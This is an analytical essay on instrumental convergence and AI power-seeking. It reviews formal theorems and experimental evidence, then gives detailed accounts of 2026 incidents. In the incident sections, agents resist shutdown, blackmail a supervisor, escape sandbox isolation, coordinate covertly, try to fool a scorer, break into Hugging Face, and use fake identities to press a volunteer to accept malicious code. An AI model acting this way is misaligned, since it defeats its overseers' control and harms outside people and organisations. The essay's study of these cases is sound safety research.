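Joe Carlsmith's argument, which Thorstad takes as a leading formulation, depends on the last claim. Carlsmith holds that by 2070 people will be able to build powerful AI agents and will have strong incentives to do so. He expects agents with the wrong goals to be much easier to build than agents with the right ones, and still attractive enough to use. He also expects some of them to seek power over people, and this power-seeking to grow until humanity has permanently lost control.

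Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith do not require a perfect optimiser. Omohundro's conclusion covers most highly capable systems, although Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate his claim with a maximiser whose only goal is paperclips. Bostrom refers to intelligent agents in general. Carlsmith refers to agents that pursue objectives, and says only that they will have incentives to gain power "other things equal". The assumption of perfect optimisation comes from the attempts to prove the thesis.

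### Taking resources from a region

Benson-Tilsen and Soares imagine a world of separate regions. At each step, an agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on the resources it puts there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent always follows the best strategy available, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. It is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's final states equally.

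Their main proof concerns an agent that is indifferent to some region. Let *u* be the value of the best result the agent can achieve elsewhere without taking anything from that region. Suppose it can extract resources from the region and get back whatever it invests, as solar panels eventually repay the energy used to make them. If those resources would let it achieve a result worth more than *u*, no strategy that leaves them alone is optimal, so the agent takes them. If the agent does care about the region, but the region's best and worst states differ in value by at most *d*, it still takes the resources whenever they lead to a result worth more than *u* + *d*.

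A toy example represents each region as a row of cells, each containing a 0 or a 1. The agent can burn a cell, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and can use one unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible. Suppose its own region contains three 0s, and people live in another region of three cells whose contents don't matter to its goal. If the agent uses only its own region, it can burn one 0 to change another, and finish with a single 1. If it burns the people's three cells instead, it finishes with three.

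An agent that also wanted 1s in the people's region would change the 0s there into 1s, or burn them, regardless of which pattern the people preferred. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that an agent's interest in a region doesn't protect the people in it unless the agent wants much the same things as they do.

In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, plentiful resources elsewhere don't protect a region as long as the agent can use more. Some critics had argued that a powerful AI would ignore Earth because space contains so many resources. In the model, it would do so only if it lost more by taking Earth's resources than it gained. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this unlikely, since each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Other critics had argued that trade is a convergent goal too, but this holds in the model only while the agent gains more from trade than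 from force.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede that their model may have little bearing on which strategies a limited system would find. They are confident only that a powerful enough system that roughly maximises utility would take the resources if it could work out how.

But part of the proof also applies to satisficers. In the toy example, every strategy that leaves the people's region alone produces at most one 1. A satisficer that needs only one can leave the people alone, but a satisficer that needs two has to burn at least one of their cells. So even a system that doesn't seek the best possible result has a reason to take resources if it can't meet its standard with what it already has.

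### Counting the goals that favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) examines what we can expect an optimal agent to do when we don't know its goal. The agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. It follows the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that brings the most reward over time.

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or stay on and then settle permanently in a library or a workshop. Its reward depends on where it ends up. The three end states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order, which gives six possible orders.

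| Reward for shutdown | Reward for library | Reward for workshop | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases. If staying on led to nine end states instead of two, it would be best in nine cases out of ten. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, if the options that follow one action contain a copy of the options that follow another, the first action is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any set of rewards as the second.

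They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve different goals from there:

power of a state = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × average over goals of (best total reward from that state − reward for the state itself)

Here *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards, and the fraction in front turns the total into an average per step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the power of shutdown is 1/2, because the agent can't choose what comes next. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two random rewards.

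The tendency disappears if the agent considers only its next step. Shutting down and staying on each lead to a single next state, and before we know the rewards, each state is equally likely to have the higher reward. Turner and colleagues' result therefore requires an agent that looks more than one step ahead as well as optimising.

It also counts goals without accounting for how likely a real system is to have each of them. An agent successfully trained to value shutdown most will shut down, even though most rearrangements of its rewards would favour staying on. Nor does a tendency to stay on show that an agent would seize resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

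### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved a similar result without assuming that the agent is optimal. They assumed instead that it is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings, such as the rewards it learns from, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. An agent is retargetable from set A to set B if some swap turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. If *n* different swaps do this and never produce the same setting twice, then settings that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least *n* to one.

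Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If the character goes left, a ghost kills it. If it goes right, it can reach a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes score 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Whenever the ghost has the highest score, swapping its score with either fruit's makes surviving the better choice.

The next table repeats this count for a range of decision rules. It gives each rule's chance of avoiding the ghost, averaged over the six possible orders of the scores. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the maximiser, the random choice and the rule that always picks the ghost. The other rows extend the count to other rules.

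| Rule | Average chance of avoiding the ghost |
|---|---|
| Pick the highest score | 67% |
| Pick any outcome at random | 67% |
| Pick the lowest score | 67% |
| Pick at random from outcomes that score at least 5 | 67% |
| Take the first outcome that scores at least 5, considering the ghost first | 33% |
| Take the first outcome that scores at least 5, considering the fruit first | 100% |
| Always pick the ghost | 0% |

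The first four rules give the same answer because none of them treats the ghost differently from the fruit. Across all the orders, they choose each outcome a third of the time on average, and two of the three outcomes involve surviving. Turner and Tadepalli prove that any rule is retargetable if its choices depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes. This includes a satisficer that picks at random from the options that are good enough.

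However, satisficing usually means taking the first acceptable option, so the search order matters. A satisficer that considers shutdown first will accept it much more often than one that considers it last. The result doesn't cover such a rule in general. It also doesn't automatically cover a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction of a set of ordinary actions, because the agent's choice depends on which actions count as ordinary.

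The result does cover a simple learner in another video game, Montezuma's Revenge, which begins with a choice of five moves. The learner tries moves for a while, partly at random, then settles on the one that seemed to earn the most reward. It can settle on a bad move because it never tried a better one. Even so, at least four times as many reward settings lead it to one of the other four moves as lead it to "down".

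The agent still needs some competence. Picking an outcome at random and then bringing it about takes skill, as driving to a randomly chosen town does, whereas turning the steering wheel at random takes none. DQN, an early game-playing system, never found its way out of the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward setting could make it seek anything outside. A later system, Go-Explore, explores far better, and Turner and Tadepalli think it is probably much more retargetable. They expect training methods in general to become more retargetable as they improve. On this account, greater capability matters because it lets an agent reach more outcomes, and an agent can do that without being close to optimal.

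A system whose heuristics are tied to actions can behave very differently from one whose heuristics are tied to outcomes. Suppose the character in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless it climbs down a ladder at the start. If the system's settings attach rewards to final outcomes, most settings will lead the character down the ladder, because it can reach many more outcomes if it survives. If they attach rewards to opening moves, most will favour one of the other four moves, and the character will die. Turner and Tadepalli find the second kind of system less worrying but also less useful. Whether a system chooses actions for their later consequences therefore matters more than whether it optimises perfectly.

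### An agent with unknown desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines the step from "this would be useful to have" to "the agent will probably pursue it". Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values his time more and might fail anyway. To see what rationality alone would lead an AI to do, he imagines a perfectly rational agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires.

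If this agent makes a single choice between two actions, it is equally likely to prefer either. If it has three or more options, it is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. An action with many possible results mixes ones the agent loves with ones it hates, so its expected utility is usually near the middle. An action with a certain result can be excellent or terrible, which gives it a better chance of being the best option. When Gallow assumes that the random desires follow a bell curve, the spread of an action's expected utility is proportional to

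√(*p*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + *p*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> + …)

where the *p*s are the probabilities of its possible results. This is 1 for a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.5 for four equally likely results. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent chooses the three options with probabilities of 38, 33 and 29 per cent, so the bias can be small.

He finds two more biases in choices that unfold over time. One is towards actions that allow more choices later. If there are five prizes, and the agent can take one today or choose among the other four tomorrow, it takes today's prize only if it likes that one best, so it waits 80 per cent of the time. The other bias is towards keeping its desires. Suppose the agent can keep its present desires and choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make it choose the first prize. Two of the three possible histories involve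 keeping its desires, so it keeps them about two times in three.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, new technology or more resources. He shows that a bias towards options that allow more later choices isn't a bias towards survival. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so a random agent will usually play.

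He also doubts that these biases make human extinction the default outcome. A future without people might be more predictable, but an attempt to get rid of them could unfold in many unpredictable ways. An action can also be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. He concludes that the biases only weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

The best reply challenges Gallow's assumption about what the agent wants. He gives a random value to each complete history, including how the agent reached the outcome, so his agent is as likely to prefer coffee fetched without extra resources as coffee fetched with them. But an agent that wants the coffee delivered and doesn't care how has a reason to get extra resources if they would raise its chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent. The same is true for many other goals of this kind, such as delivering letters.

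Gallow allows desires about the route because an AI that loves calculating the digits of pi might not want to take a break to deal with humanity. But he accepts as fair the concern that training an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task than to have any other random desire. If so, random desires are a poor model of real AI systems, and we can't use either his result or the simple counting arguments to judge how likely such a system is to seek resources.

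### When near-absolute power is within reach

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He also assumes an expected-utility maximiser with randomly generated goals, but assigns utility only to final outcomes. He measures power by the range of probabilities an agent can bring about. If one position gives such an agent every option that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first position lets it improve on every option in the second, whatever its goal, it will almost certainly choose the first.

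A general-purpose resource such as money, energy or computing power comes close to this second case, because it raises the chance of success for almost any goal. Survival fits the first case, because a destroyed agent has no choices left, while a surviving one can usually get much the same result as destruction by doing nothing. Gallow had warned that some definitions make it trivially true that power is valuable. Tarsney accepts that his results are elementary, but they imply that an agent may make sacrifices or take risks to gain power.

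Real choices usually open some options and close others, and then we often can't say which position gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goal. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 25 per cent, and the other nine share the rest equally. An agent that likes nine of the outcomes and hates the tenth prefers the first position, because a good result is certain there and only 92 per cent likely in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, where its chance of getting that outcome is 25 per cent instead of 11. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

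The problem matters less if an agent has a real chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would want such power. Tarsney therefore thinks the thesis is more predictive for an AI that could dominate the world than for one that must coexist with many rivals of similar strength.

Even then, whether an agent should seek power depends on how likely it is to reach its goal without it. Suppose that probability is *q*, and that a bid for near-absolute power works with probability *s*. A successful bid makes reaching the goal practically certain, but a failed one means the agent never reaches it. The bid is then worthwhile only if *s* is greater than *q*. An agent that is already 99.9 per cent likely to succeed should refuse any bid less certain than that, while an agent with a 1 per cent chance should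 accept a bid that works 2 per cent of the time. Bostrom's counting AI therefore has a strong reason to be careful if it could lose its paperclips in a failed bid, but an agent with a very ambitious goal has much less to lose.

The best reply to Tarsney's argument is that, although near-absolute power is attractive in itself, the attraction may not outweigh the risk of trying to get it. He doesn't estimate that risk. He also points out that his kind of power isn't always at other people's expense. If friends are ordering pizza and each would happily accept anyone else's suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

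Tarsney answers that precise probabilities don't matter if the stakes are high enough, because even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent sought power would be alarming. This is a good reason to take precautions, but his results don't establish that the chance is that high. He leaves open whether developers will find it hard to give AI agents the goals they want. He also doubts the usual arguments that advanced agents must maximise expected utility. A satisficer that already has an acceptable option would have no reason to give anything up for a more powerful position.

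### From staying on to taking over

Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish the strongest claim he considers, that many agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity. He first objects that Turner and colleagues' theorems are about avoiding shutdown. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI from taking over, but not why it would want to. An agent may also keep its options open to help people or save whales.

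He also shows that the counting can give strange results. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent counts sheep for ever and can always move from one sheep to any other. If the network is large enough, Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that most rearrangements of the rewards favour entering it. A sophisticated agent would probably regard all the sheep as much the same, in which case counting states does little to help us predict what it will do. If it didn't, adding such a network might be an easy way to make AI safe.

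One can accept this and still defend instrumental convergence by counting goals instead of states. Every sheep is as useless as shutdown to an agent that wants coffee delivered or a disease cured, so adding more sheep makes no difference. Resources in the outside world are useful for both goals. But this defence lacks the theorem's mathematical generality and relies on a judgement about which goals AI systems are likely to have.

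Thorstad's most basic objection is that we can't learn how an agent came to have its values by rearranging them. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but this doesn't make him any more likely to become one, because his upbringing and education didn't shuffle his values at random. He thinks an AI that is good at learning values could be equally reliable, even if its training data were far from perfect.

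This objection is strongest where training determines a system's goals, and weaker where several goals would have led to the same behaviour in training, because the system could then have learned any of them. Thorstad accepts that systems sometimes learn the wrong goal, but notes that the known examples mostly involve very simple systems and fall far short of a takeover. He once asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer looking for a cure for cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer suggests that GPT-4o could recognise why the plan was wrong, but a single conversation can't show what a more capable agent would do with a long task and real resources.

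A system can also do great harm without meeting Thorstad's standard of permanent and catastrophic disempowerment. An agent could take over a city's computers to finish its work faster without trying to rule the world. His objections are therefore stronger against predictions of human extinction than against predictions of smaller conflicts over resources.

### What efficiency changes

The efficiency objection weakens scenarios in which an AI acquires resources only to become slightly more certain. If each check takes even a little time or energy, the AI eventually stops because the gain in certainty is too small to justify another check.

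Other reasons to seek resources are much stronger. Suppose a delivery robot has a 95 per cent chance of finishing its round if it stays on and none if someone switches it off. Staying on is worth 0.95 to it, about a hundred billion times the value of the tenth check in the counting example. The robot could work this out with very little calculation, or learn it from a few interrupted rounds. It might still let people switch it off if it valued their instructions, but not to save the effort of calculating.

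An efficient agent also has reason not to acquire things when doing so is slow. Gallow gives the example of an AI that wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It shouldn't stop to invent new technology or hoard resources, because that would delay the milk. Taking power from people who resist is likely to be slower and riskier still, so an agent that can do its job without a struggle has a good reason to avoid one. But this restraint depends on what the agent wants, and Gallow warns against assuming that we know what an alien intelligence would consider a drawback.

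An agent with limited computing power can even have a reason to acquire more, whereas one that could instantly work out the best action would gain nothing from another computer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest that limited agents may have convergent goals that a perfect reasoner lacks, such as getting more computing power, finding out facts that are hard to compute and becoming more rational.

In Horvitz's simplest case, the quality of an answer after an hour is 1 − e<sup>−*k*</sup>, where *k* can stand for the speed of the agent's hardware. At a speed of 1, the quality is 63 per cent. Doubling the speed raises it to 86 per cent, and doubling it again, to 98. A third doubling adds less than 2 points. The agent therefore has a strong reason to get its first few extra machines and a much weaker one to get more. An agent with a single task may soon have enough, but one with many tasks, or a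 research problem that gets harder as it makes progress, can keep finding uses for more.

However, a limited agent may want more computing power and still want fewer options to choose between. Gallow points out that a longer list of options takes longer to consider, so it can be rational to prefer a short list that someone else has chosen. The theorems treat extra options as harmless because they leave out the effort of choosing.

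An agent also doesn't have to work out each time that resources are useful. If spare time, money and continued access have helped with many tasks in training, it may learn a heuristic such as "keep your options open", and may keep applying it where it no longer helps. Thorstad mentions a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it in an environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. A better optimiser would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough.

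A safer rule such as "stop when the operator tells you to" takes just as little computation as "keep your options open", and a system could learn either, depending on which one its training rewarded.

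## Have existing systems pursued instrumental goals?

Evidence about which rules AI systems have learned comes from experiments and, since 2026, from real incidents. In May 2025, Salib and Goldstein wrote that language models didn't behave like maximisers, and gave Claude 4 and GPT-5 as examples. They argued that, on the classic view, large gains in reasoning should have made models increasingly likely to maximise, yet the models' goals in conversation looked roughly human. Researchers have since included both models in experiments on resisting shutdown, and in July 2026 later OpenAI models broke into another company's computers.

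Their warning about reasoning models concerned reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results instead of for resembling human text. They compared it with the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people sometimes can't understand. They thought the human-like goals a model had picked up through imitation might drift when training rewarded only correct answers.

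### Does reinforcement learning increase it?

One way to test whether a model pursues instrumental goals is to put its interests in conflict with people's, as *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) does. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) groups this test with others that make a model choose between benefiting people and benefiting itself.

A model may refuse to let someone delete it because it wants to survive, because it thinks its users need it, or because it is writing what an AI in such a story would say. The refusal alone doesn't show which, so *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* looks for logical inconsistencies in a model's decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing an outdated program, then recommend keeping it after learning that the program is the model itself. If nothing else has changed,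 concern for itself is a likely explanation.

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested the warning more directly by comparing snapshots of OLMo-3 from different stages of its training. They measured how often the model showed instrumental behaviour, which covers self-preservation, acquiring resources, deception and resisting oversight. The rate was 25.0 per cent before reinforcement learning, rose to 46.1 per cent after about 200 training steps and fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. In preliminary results for a 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.53 per cent at the start to 22.37 per cent at the end.

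More reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always lead to more instrumental behaviour, though stopping at step 200 would have left the model with almost twice its original rate. The result may not apply to other kinds of training. OLMo-3 was rewarded for answers that a program could verify. Rewarding a model for getting round an obstacle could have the opposite effect, and OpenAI later found signs of this in its own training.

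### Ignoring a shutdown

Researchers often use refusal to shut down as a stand-in for power-seeking, according to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with earlier attempts to teach apes language. In a well-known test, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave 13 leading models mathematics problems. Each model ran a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script that shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88 to 95 per cent of the time.

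Thorstad isn't surprised by these rates. The models had been told to finish the problems, and nothing indicated that the shutdown would do more than interrupt the work. An office worker may cancel a computer restart that would interrupt a job without caring about the computer.

Clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown, as expected if unclear instructions were the cause. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with a shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task reduced its rate to 67 per cent, and telling it that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced the rate to 2 per cent.

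In 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, made the strengthened instruction even clearer by telling three leading models to comply by asking for the next problem as usual. The models stopped resisting. They also didn't resist when told that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable model. This is hard to reconcile with a strong desire to survive, which would have given the models more reason to resist once they knew the shutdown was permanent.

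Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist shutdown in some situations. He doubts that this is much evidence about future systems whose actions would cause a catastrophe, because the test involved one harmless task and the strongest resistance came from one of the 13 models.

These are good reasons not to predict a catastrophe from the test. But instrumental convergence doesn't require an AI to value its own survival. Staying on was useful for finishing the problems, and three capable models found a way to do so without being told to. The clarified versions show that the behaviour depended on how the models interpreted their instructions. This makes the behaviour easier to correct, at least when someone thinks of the right instruction in advance.

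In a second experiment, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 4 access to fictional emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

In this experiment, the model acted to prevent the shutdown itself, which the models in the mathematics test might have treated as a mere interruption. However, the emails supplied both a motive for blackmail and the means, and training on human writing exposes a model to many stories in which a character uses such a secret. The experiment shows that a leading model could resort to blackmail in a situation that invited it. It doesn't show whether the model wished to keep running or was imitating a familiar plot, and it provides little evidence of how often such situations arise at work.

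*Lessons from a Chimp* also describes AI agents that played chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. They occasionally cheated by changing the position on the board, especially after being told they couldn't win by normal play. Impossible tasks also played a large part in what happened at OpenAI a year later.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. Some got around both restrictions and shared what they learned on an improvised message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI reports that the agents downloaded four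 private code repositories.

OpenAI then let three outside investigators examine the agents' records on its premises for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) put the number of agents on the message board at about 1,200, of which about 700 joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

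Many of the agents had tasks they couldn't complete in the intended way. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations. These 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the target. But they had read the research paper that describes the test, and they concluded that the scorer would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have submitted the flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face partly in the hope of finding records showing how the scorer worked.

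METR judged that the attack seemed to be mainly about understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers. It based this judgement partly on the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI system sorted their reasons, and most agents had several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
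| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Carry out work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| Reset the target program | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

About 60 per cent of these agents focused mainly on the scorer, and about 30 per cent focused mainly on solutions or records. METR didn't check this classification closely and found the two motives hard to tell apart. OpenAI's simpler account is that the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online.

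The agents' written reasoning is better evidence of motive here than a model's answer to a question about itself. The agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, perhaps because they didn't expect the scorer to read their reasoning. But the investigators had about 1,300 very long records and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of them. METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may make the agents' reasons sound better than they were.

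### A search for certainty or a habit?

The agents resemble Bostrom's counting AI, but that AI responds to a tiny chance of error, whereas the agents thought the scorer would probably reject their flags. If they had been right, information about the scorer would have been very valuable to them, and an agent that calculated the value of each further step could have kept searching for a long time.

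At least one agent stopped when the expected gain was small. It had set up an experiment in tampering with the scoring process. Minutes before submitting its work, it estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and put the risk of ruining its own task at perhaps more than 20 per cent, so it removed the experiment. These were rough guesses, but no plausible correction would have changed the decision. We would expect this restraint if the efficiency objection is right. However, the agent was weighing only its own chance of success, and that kind of calculation does not protect a company like Hugging Face.

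A habit of looking for extra access explains other parts of the incident better. METR found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and just hoped to find something interesting. OpenAI found that the internal model's training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one task, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool for this, so it took control of the computer to change the time.

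This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that OpenAI examined. Agents in training had also begun leaving each other messages in places not meant for communication. Serious cases, such as sharing data without permission, rose sharply. Rewards like these could teach a model a heuristic such as "keep your options open".

Both explanations are probably right. Habit would explain why the agents so readily looked for a way around the test, and their mistaken belief about the scorer would explain why they continued after they had the flags. Researchers could check this by telling similar agents, truthfully, that the scorer checks only the flag. If the agents submitted the flag and stopped, doubt about the scorer must have driven most of the later activity. If they went on breaking into other systems, habit would be the better explanation. METR could not run experiments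 on the internal model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

The agents pursued some instrumental goals much more than others. They collected login details, internet access and control of other computers, but many showed little concern for their own survival. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their run or make them fail, so that others could learn from the result. One reasoned that the sacrifice was rational because its own prospects were "maybe already near zero".

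On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot". A reader replied that the problem may be simpler, because communicating, hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help a system that is trying very hard to complete a task. This fits most of what the agents did, but it doesn't explain why some of them gave up their own chances in order to help agents with different tasks. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and suspects they learned to cooperate more widely than it intended.

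### Did poor reasoning hold the agents back?

The agents made many mistakes. They misjudged how the scorer worked, confidently predicted events from very little data, and sometimes thought that Hugging Face might be hosting the programs they had to break into. These mistakes wasted effort but didn't prevent the attack, and the mistake about the scorer helped to cause it. If the agents had understood the scorer better, they could have submitted their flags. That would still have been cheating, but they would have had no reason to break into another company.

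Differences between agents offered little protection either. When attempts vary at random, most may fail, but agents that share a message board can copy the one that succeeds. One agent found working login details and, a day later, a way to extract data from Hugging Face. Another agent confirmed the method and posted it. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

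OpenAI had given the agents different amounts of computation for reasoning, and those with more were more likely to use the message board. The extra reasoning may have led them to it, or they may have had more time to come across it. Either way, limiting how long an agent could work may have reduced this behaviour, but limiting how well it reasoned did not.

METR also found that many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretences. Such objections rarely changed what the agents did. The investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, but none tried.

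### Nineteen actions in 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a smaller incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents powered by seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In ten runs, or about 8 per cent, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, divided between the models as follows.

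| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These rates are only a rough guide to the models' tendencies because the ten runs were not independent. Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

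In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to approve the code, then edited its earlier activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. The volunteer refused. Mythos 5 tried to deceive people directly, whereas the agents at OpenAI had aimed nearly all their deception at an automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to hide from people.

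AISI attributes the behaviour to persistence in pursuit of the assigned task. Some of its prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs where they had everything they needed, so these errors are only part of the explanation. AISI can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world. An agent that thought the volunteer was a character in an exercise would still have used deception as a means to its goal, but it would not have chosen to deceive a real person.

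### From special tests to ordinary use

Both organisations had tested the models under unusual conditions. To measure the models' full abilities, they had switched off filters that normally block dangerous hacking. AISI had also given its agents open internet access without forbidding them to use it for social engineering. OpenAI had let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

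The rates therefore can't be applied directly to ordinary use. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software used in its commercial products. The tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. A second model that reviews risky actions would also have flagged most of the dangerous steps in the attempts OpenAI checked.

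A large reduction can still leave many cases if people use a system often enough. If AISI's rate of 8 per cent fell by a factor of 100, agents would still take unsanctioned action in about 800 of every million runs. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because most everyday tasks are much easier than AISI's challenge and don't involve hacking.

The behaviour at OpenAI began with an ordinary problem, files that agents couldn't reach, rather than with a hacking test. On 8 May 2026, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open without internet access. After working on the problem for a long time, it tried to break through the restriction. Four days later, an agent that needed a missing scientific file left a note asking other agents to upload it. Neither agent had the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products.

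## Can an AI be built to stop at good enough?

OpenAI's product safeguards monitor an agent from outside. Some safety researchers want to change how the agent itself chooses, so that it stops once its work is good enough. Heavy computing requirements don't achieve this, because an agent that stops only to save computation runs more checks when each one needs less, as the counting AI did. An agent designed to stop at good enough would run the same number of checks regardless of how much computation each one needed.

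### Why a target is not enough

Bostrom's counting AI has a modest target, but it maximises the probability of having reached that target, and every recount raises that probability. Suppose instead that it accepts any plan with at least a 95 per cent chance of success. If its first count has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, stopping there has a 99 per cent chance of success, so the AI doesn't need to recount.

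The exact form of the standard matters. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011) describes an agent that needs an expected total of nine paperclips, so it can stop once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. A commenter pointed out that this agent would also accept one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> of making 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, because the expected total is ten. A designer could rule out this gamble by giving no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth. But an agent that maximised the capped total would start recounting again to be as sure as possible of all nine. A standard of "at least a 95 per cent chance of nine paperclips" avoids both problems.

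The designer must also decide what happens if the agent's estimate falls later. One reply to Armstrong's post points out that if the estimate must never drop below the standard, the agent could obey the rule by blinding itself or switching itself off, because it would then receive no evidence that could lower the estimate. A rule that applies only when the agent picks a plan gives it no reason to act on signs that the plan is failing.

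### A satisficer may create a maximiser

Armstrong's main objection is that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser. A maximiser can expect at least as much utility as a satisficer with the same utility function, because it never passes up a better option. So if a satisficer has a plan that meets its standard, becoming a maximiser will meet that standard too. When the plan is complicated and the agent can easily rewrite its own program, becoming a maximiser may be easier than carrying out the plan.

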